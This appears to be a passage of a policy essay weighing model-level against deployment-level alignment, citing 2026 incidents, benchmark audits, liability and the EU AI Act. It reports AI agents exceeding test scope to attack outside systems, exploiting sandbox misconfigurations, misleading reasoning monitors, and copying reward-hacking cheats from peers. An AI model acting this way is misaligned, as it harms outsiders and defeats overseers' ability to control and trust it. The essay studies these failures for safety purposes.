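Anthropic itself leaned towards this reading at first. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic who says the company also wrote to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and in September it called the models' behaviour misaligned. But it still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

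The case for blaming the deployment form is even stronger in a separate AISI test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as it normally did at the time. Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the Philadelphia case, the instructions barred Claude from logging in, making purchases or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms. In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

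The counter-reading is right that a different form would have prevented much of this harm. That doesn't make the model irrelevant, because harm to outsiders required both a connection and a model that misused it:

chance of outside harm = chance of a connection × chance of harmful action if connected

Suppose 1 test in 100 is connected by mistake. (This figure is invented, but the harm figures use rates from Anthropic's simulation.) With Mythos 5, about 8 tests in 1,000 would do harm. Replacing it with Mythos 5.1 would reduce that to 3. Keeping Mythos 5 but catching nine in ten of the bad connections would reduce it to 0.8, and doing both would reduce it to 0.3. In this example, better isolation helps more than the better model. Perfect isolation would bring the figure to zero, but Anthropic thought its tests were already isolated.

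The formula also treats the two chances as separate, even though some safeguards depend on the model's behaviour. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. The kind that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted Mythos 5's statements that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen did better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that stops an attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

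It is also much easier to isolate a test than a product, because a coding agent may need to download packages and a shopping agent has to submit forms. Anthropic thinks behaviour as serious as the PyPI attack is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and says Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It still says Claude should behave well when other protections fail.

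### Which forms capability makes possible

A company can't hand over a job that its model can't do, just as driverless taxis had to wait until the software could drive without help. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

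People therefore had to stay involved in such projects, whether or not anyone had decided they should. Oversight that exists only because a model needs help will tend to disappear once the model can work alone. AI research may be approaching that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company can choose to keep people in charge even when its models no longer need help, but doing so will slow it down.

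Greater capability can also rule out some forms of deployment. Any form that relies on containment needs a sandbox, a closed environment that the model can't leave, and a more capable model is better at finding gaps. Anthropic's August review of its internal tests found that models had used several sandbox misconfigurations, though without compromising anything outside, and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox itself. Containment still worked when engineers set it up correctly, so Benton's prediction had not come true by then.

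### Rare failures of powerful models

As models become more capable, a failure can become less frequent and more dangerous at the same time. For each task:

expected harm = chance of failure × harm per failure

In a hypothetical example, an older model fails once in 10,000 tasks and does $1,000 of damage each time, an average of 10 cents per task. Its successor fails once in a million tasks but does $1 billion of damage each time, an average of $1,000 per task. If a better deployment form caught 99% of the successor's failures, the average would still be $10 per task, a hundred times the older model's. The form would have to limit the damage each failure can do, for example by restricting what the model can access, though that may also make the model less useful.

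Testing gives weak assurance about rare failures. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in a million tasks would take about three million tests without a failure, all representative of real use. Anthropic can run very many tests, but making them representative is harder. Before the 2026 incidents, it had never tried a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

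In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

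The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

If limited capability keeps the risk low, that protection will weaken as models improve, even if their dispositions and safeguards stay the same. METR's grounds for confidence had been somewhat different in March, when it judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026). Such a record is good evidence against common failures but little evidence against very rare ones, and a developer can't have it before release.

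This is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that a system will earn trust in minor tasks first. That process should expose a model that fails often, but one that fails once in a million tasks will probably pass. The 2026 incidents happened during the testing meant to show whether a model deserves more trust.

### A rule for sorting harms

Imagining the same model in a different deployment form, and then a different model in the same form, can help show which one a harm depends on. If the new form would remove most of the harm but the new model would not, the harm depends mainly on the form. If the reverse is true, it depends mainly on the model. If either change would make a large difference, or if it would take both, the harm depends on both.

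Each change has to leave a system that still does its job. Otherwise every harm would depend on form, since switching a system off prevents all of them.

| Harm | Same model, different form | Same form, different model | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty robotaxi miles | Letting cars wait at the curb cut driving by over a third in a simulation | Ride-hailing cars with human drivers also run more than 40% empty | Form |
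| Hostile posts at the top of a feed | New ranking weights change the order | Better predictions serve the same weights | Form |
| Phishing emails | A scanner can check the link | No model can judge a page it doesn't see | Form |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | An instruction to be truthful cut the rise by about two-thirds | GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory | Both |
| Attacks on outsiders during tests | Isolation would have prevented them | Newer models did severe harm in about 30% of simulated runs, down from 80% | Both |
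| Flattery after the GPT-4o update | A new system prompt was not enough | OpenAI went back to the earlier version | Model |
| Harmful replies from Therabot's predecessors | The purpose was the same throughout | Different training data largely fixed them | Model |

As models improve, a harm that depended mainly on deployment can come to depend on capability. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk over existing tools in automated vulnerability detection. By the autumn of 2026, an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. Harms therefore need to be sorted again when a much more capable model arrives.

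For a catastrophe that has never happened, the entries in both columns are guesses, so it makes sense to ask what would happen if the chosen safeguard failed once. If people could repair the damage, they can start with the cheaper change and learn from the result. If they couldn't, they should change both the model and the deployment form, even if one change looks sufficient.

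## What it would mean to align deployments as well as models

Model-level alignment changes how a model behaves, mainly through training. Deployment-level alignment changes or tests the form in which people use a model, so that its effects on them are good. Most published alignment tests score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, but a product built on a high-scoring model can still serve its users badly.

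### What a model's score leaves out

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as a function of three things:

behaviour = f(model, scaffolding, context)

Scaffolding is what engineers build around the model, such as the prompt, memory, tools and interface. Context covers who uses the system, for what task and under whose supervision. Suppose two medical advice systems run on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction straight away, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal this difference.

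Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders score 16 existing benchmarks (standard tests) on eight dimensions to find out what the tests measure. Each benchmark got 0 for a dimension it did not cover, 1 for one it touched on and 2 for one it measured explicitly.

| Dimension | Benchmarks that measure it explicitly |
|---|---|
| Clearing up a vague request | Rifts |
| Letting the user steer how the system reaches an answer | None |
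| Helping the user check the answer | None |
| Keeping track of earlier turns | MT-Bench, CURATe, τ-bench, Common Ground |
| Maintaining a shared understanding with the user | Rifts, Common Ground |
| Sharing the work of noticing and correcting mistakes | Common Ground |
| Adapting to the particular user | CURATe |
| Working within realistic rules and lines of authority | τ-bench |

None of the 16 scored 1 or higher for helping the user check the answer. Using real conversations did not solve the problem. WildBench draws on more than a million chat logs but scores only a single reply.

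The audit covers only published benchmarks, so it doesn't show what companies test in private. The result also depends on the choice of dimensions. Vishwarupe and colleagues took them from research on how people work with computers, including three from their own earlier studies, and they concede that a list drawn from machine-learning safety would give a different result.

A second study tested whether the missing measurements matter. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts, including a plain chatbot prompt and one that told the model to state its uncertainty and assumptions and offer ways to check the answer. Two coders scored the 180 transcripts without knowing which prompt the model had received. The table shows results for two of the models on questions that left out something important.

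| Average score for helping the user check the answer (0–2) | Plain prompt | Prompt to support checking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |

The two models scored nearly the same with the plain prompt, so a company that tested only plain chat would have had no reason to prefer either. Changing only the prompt did not improve GPT-4o's score, but changing both the prompt and the model raised the score by 1.67 points. The third model, Llama 4 Scout, did best with the plain prompt. The comparison is limited by its small sample (12 transcripts in each cell) and by GPT-4o being much the older model. No users took part, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have caught more mistakes.

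Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that nobody can close the gap at the model level. Their results show at least as clearly that a prompt can't always close it. A deployment can also be better or worse than a model test implies. Claude did far better with the right prompt than in plain chat, so their suggestion to treat evidence from a model test as only an upper bound for claims about a deployment is wrong if taken literally.

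They propose a six-row form to accompany any claim that a system is aligned. Its rows cover the level of the claim, the evidence about the model, the evidence about interaction with users, the scaffolding, the context, and the combinations to which the evidence applies. "Not measured" is an acceptable entry. A company could still leave most rows empty, but readers could see which ones were missing.

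### Why aligned parts may not make a safe whole

Better tests of this kind would still examine one system at a time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that even a system that perfectly met an agreed specification could do serious harm once many people and other systems interacted with it.

As part of the argument, Großmann cites work by Ensign and colleagues on feedback in software that sends police where records show the most crime. In an invented example, two districts have equal crime, but one starts with 11 recorded offences and the other with 10. If the only patrol goes each day to the district with more recorded offences and finds five there, the records stand at 61 and 10 after ten days, even though every entry is accurate and each decision follows the data.

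Permitted help can also enable harm that someone could not otherwise have done. A group of hackers might give up on an unfamiliar system but succeed with a model that explains its architecture and interprets its logs, even though neither request is objectionable on its own. Combining agents that behave well individually can also lead to bad behaviour. In a study by Shen and colleagues that Großmann describes, organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics, even though developers had trained the underlying models to follow the same ethical principles.

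Großmann concludes that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a guarantee for each model does not carry over to a group of them, so the group needs a separate guarantee. The same problem arises when the group deals with institutions, which have their own incentives.

This is a sound argument against relying on model training alone, but it applies equally to deployments. A well-tested tutoring app might also have bad effects once every school used it, so the argument supports monitoring after release more than work at any particular level. The evidence about groups is also incomplete, as Großmann acknowledges, because none of the studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Even if model training isn't sufficient, it could still be the best measure to fund first.

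### Cheating that spreads between agents

The most direct evidence on groups comes from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session of a model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave the agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed them not to write code tailored to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

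Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Some agents worked in teams with a shared record of one another's code, usually labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

| What a GPT-5.6 Luna agent had in view | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
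| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. In some experiments, most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected.

A developer who tested this model alone would have measured a cheating rate of 7%, but the same model cheated almost every time once a teammate had got away with cheating. The wording of the instructions mattered even without a teammate. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this.

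Vaid suggests that when a cheat is accepted, agents take it to mean that cheating is allowed, and some agents wrote this in their reasoning. Agents could also see working code in the record for a test that no honest solution could pass, which would explain why many also copied cheats that had been rejected.

The effect depends heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start.

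Something similar seems to have happened outside the laboratory. Großmann quotes one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, but added "task impossible, peers doing it." Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* lists that attack with two others, including one in which Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing a volunteer to accept malicious code.

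In Vaid's results, after seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. These results suggest that starting a new session for each task would remove much of the carry-over without retraining.

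### Trials, whole-system tests and monitoring

Randomised trials of product designs give the strongest evidence about effects on users. Companies can run them on their customers, schools can run them on their classes, and outside researchers can change a feed with a browser extension, as they did in the ranking trials. The Turkish chatbot trial is a good example to follow because it tested students later, without the chatbot. Companies already run many A/B tests, but Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that clicks and retention measure whether a product meets its deployer's goals, which may not be the user's. Trials, like tests of models, are poor at finding rare harms.

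Developers and deployers can test a whole system before release, including its prompt, tools and filters. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, for example, replays earlier conversations with a new model to estimate how it will behave in use. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), OpenAI says this improved its risk estimates, exposed one kind of misbehaviour before release and made models less likely to recognise they were being tested. But the people in those conversations were talking to an older model, so a replay can't show how they would have responded to the new one, or how people would use a product that doesn't exist yet.

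Monitoring by whoever runs the system can catch problems that the tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Großmann wants monitoring to extend to effects on society that no single company is well placed to see, such as AI-written submissions overwhelming a public office. In research that Großmann cites, monitoring became less reliable when agents knew about it.

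### Outside assessors with inside access

A company that tests and monitors its own products can keep the results to itself. Until recently, outside evaluators usually received a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. An evaluator has to be inside the company to see whether its monitors cover every deployment and what staff do when a monitor flags something.

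Developers decide whether to give assessors access, unless a government requires it. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators took part and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or rivals if Anthropic published it, so evaluators examine it and publish their reasoned conclusions.

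METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also had the right to disclose the redactions, so outsiders know that important evidence is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, including during internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's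 alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

Critics say these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

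An assessor with the same kind of access to OpenAI's data might be able to find out whether study mode teaches users more than ordinary ChatGPT, or which designs make people uneasy when they don't have the product. OpenAI does not include either question among the subjects it lists.

### Defaults, liability and rules on uses

A company can change a default without waiting for new research, and the change reaches everyone who never opens the settings, but the company can reverse it just as easily. The NTSB asked Ford to change a default when it recommended keeping emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running. For teams of agents, Vaid suggests that a system label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings from honest agents reach the team before then.

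Liability gives companies a financial reason to look for such changes. Legislators set the rules and injured people bring the claims, as the families suing chatbot companies have done. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets people claim for medically recognised psychological harm. Großmann also wants the people and companies that deploy agents to remain identifiable and accountable. Liability works much better for severe injuries with a clear cause than for small harms spread over millions of people, because people are unlikely to sue over something like a slightly more hostile feed.

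Governments can also ban or restrict a use directly, whatever model is behind it, as the EU has done with "nudification" apps. Such a rule binds competitors too. But legislators have to define the harmful use precisely enough to cover it without banning useful ones, which they usually can't do until the harmful use has appeared.

### Models and uses in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates both models and uses, but most of the duties for uses will come later.

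| | General-purpose models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that develop the models | Companies that sell or use AI systems for listed purposes |
| Main duties | Document the model and, for the most capable, assess and reduce systemic risks | Manage risks, keep records and provide human oversight |
| Main enforcer | European Commission | National authorities |
| Date | Commission powers since 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

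The December 2027 date covers uses in fields such as hiring, education, credit and policing. The later date covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Both dates are postponements, which the Commission justified partly by delays to the technical standards companies would need.

One practical reason to start with models is that only a few companies develop the most capable ones, whereas many businesses use AI to screen job applicants or assess students. But this order leaves a gap of 16 to 24 months. The Commission can already investigate a model's developer and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An employer that uses the same model to reject applicants doesn't yet have the Act's high-risk duties, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

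The high-risk list is also based on field of use rather than measured harm, and it doesn't name companion chatbots or social media feeds. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to regulating the deployment form of feeds. It requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommender systems, pay for a yearly independent audit and offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling. A chronological feed would meet that last requirement, though the trials give little reason to expect it to reduce polarization.

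### When a deployment fix beats a model fix

Work on deployments could deserve as much effort as work on models in some cases and much less in others. Suppose two projects cost the same. A model fix cuts harm by 10% in every deployment of the model, and a deployment fix cuts it by 80% in one deployment. The deployment fix prevents more harm when:

deployment's share of all harm > 10% / 80% = 12.5%

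If all the deployments together cause 1,000 units of harm a year, the model fix removes 100. Fixing a companion app that causes 200 of those units would remove 160, so the app would be a better target than the model. Fixing a tutoring app that causes 50 would remove only 40.

If all deployments were equally harmful, the deployment fix would prevent more harm than a 10% improvement everywhere only with fewer than eight deployments. A popular model may be used in thousands of products. But harm is often very uneven. By Genevieve Oh's rough count, Grok's public replies produced about 94% of the sexualised images that came from Grok and the five leading undressing websites combined. Restricting those replies could prevent far more harm than a 10% improvement everywhere.

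Several things can move the threshold. In the table, each row changes one assumption in the original example.

| Change to the example | Share of harm above which the deployment fix wins |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Rivals' models cause 60% of the harm, so the model fix reaches only 40% | 5% |
| The same money fixes two deployments | 6.25% each, on average |
| The deployer has a 50% chance of adopting the fix and keeping it | 25% |
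| The deployer has a 10% chance of adopting the fix and keeping it | Never |

Either kind of fix can have the wider reach. A fix to one developer's model misses products that run on a rival's model or on open weights people have already downloaded. A rule on how AI is used covers all of these products, at least where the government can enforce it.

Neglected work tends to prevent more harm for the same effort, because nobody has yet done the easy parts. The benchmark audit suggests that user control and support for checking are neglected. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways and found that they focused on technical aspects and safety constraints. Many did not clearly define whose values a model should reflect. The audit and the review both cover academic work, so they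 can't show how much companies spend on their products' effects.

Fixes made in deployment are easy to reverse, which limits the harm from mistakes. A company can withdraw a new prompt in days, as OpenAI's response to the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. But this also makes the benefits less secure, because a product manager can delete a line of a prompt whenever revenue falls, while a tendency trained into a model usually stays until the next round of training.

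Severity matters because the shares in the example have to be shares of expected harm, including harm from rare disasters, and the number of users is a poor guide to expected harm. Anthropic considers its own use of its models a likelier source of catastrophe than its customers' use. If that is right, internal use is a single deployment with few users but much of the worst risk. Better isolation and monitoring there could easily pass the 12.5% threshold, so concern about catastrophe doesn't automatically favour work on the model. But the 80% would have to hold against a model that is good at finding gaps in those safeguards.

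The deployer's interests may be the biggest obstacle. For example, if a companion app's reply to goodbyes keeps people chatting without putting them off, its maker has little commercial reason to remove it. As the last row of the table shows, an excellent fix that a company will probably refuse can be worth less than a mediocre change to the model, even if that company's product causes all the harm. Liability and rules on uses make companies more likely to adopt such fixes. Developers can refuse model fixes too, but some of those fixes, such as better accuracy, also help sell the model.

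The two fixes may depend on each other, although the calculation treats them as separate. The prompt that greatly changed Claude's answers had no effect on GPT-4o's, so a deployer might have to change the model before a deployment fix would work.

### Whether this is alignment or product regulation

An alignment researcher could accept all of this and still object that it describes product regulation. A companion app that pleads with users to stay may be doing what its operator wants, and if so, it is aligned with the operator in the usual sense. Courts, transport agencies and consumer protection bodies already deal with harmful products. Relatively few people know how to study deception in a model or keep a highly capable system under control, and asking them to redesign how chatbots say goodbye would take them away from that work.

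Großmann also cautions that if every bad outcome counts as misalignment, the term explains nothing and nobody can test for it. Courts avoid this problem in negligence cases by judging people on what they could have known when they acted. Deployment-level alignment aims for good effects on people, so somebody similarly has to decide in advance which effects count, as Bastani and colleagues did when they registered their comparison of exam scores before analysing it.

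Großmann still rejects the view that alignment is only for preventing catastrophes, because that view assumes people can identify catastrophic risks beforehand. This objection is only partly convincing, because researchers can work on a danger they have already identified, such as a model that escapes its developer's control, without foreseeing every other one.

A stronger reply is that product regulators would miss some of the deployment problems most relevant to alignment. Mythos 5 attacked outside systems during a test, when there was no product for a regulator to inspect. Researchers needed the methods of alignment research to find that whether agents copy one another's cheating depends on how engineers label work in a shared record. Vishwarupe and colleagues also link support for checking a system's answers to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system on tasks that people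 struggle to judge. People can't oversee such a system well if it doesn't give them the evidence they need to check its answers.

The objection is stronger for feeds, advertisements and companions. Work on those products requires skill in running trials and enforcing consumer law, and alignment researchers have no particular advantage in either. But an agency overseeing them would need companies' experimental results and usage data, and companies currently decide which outsiders can see these.
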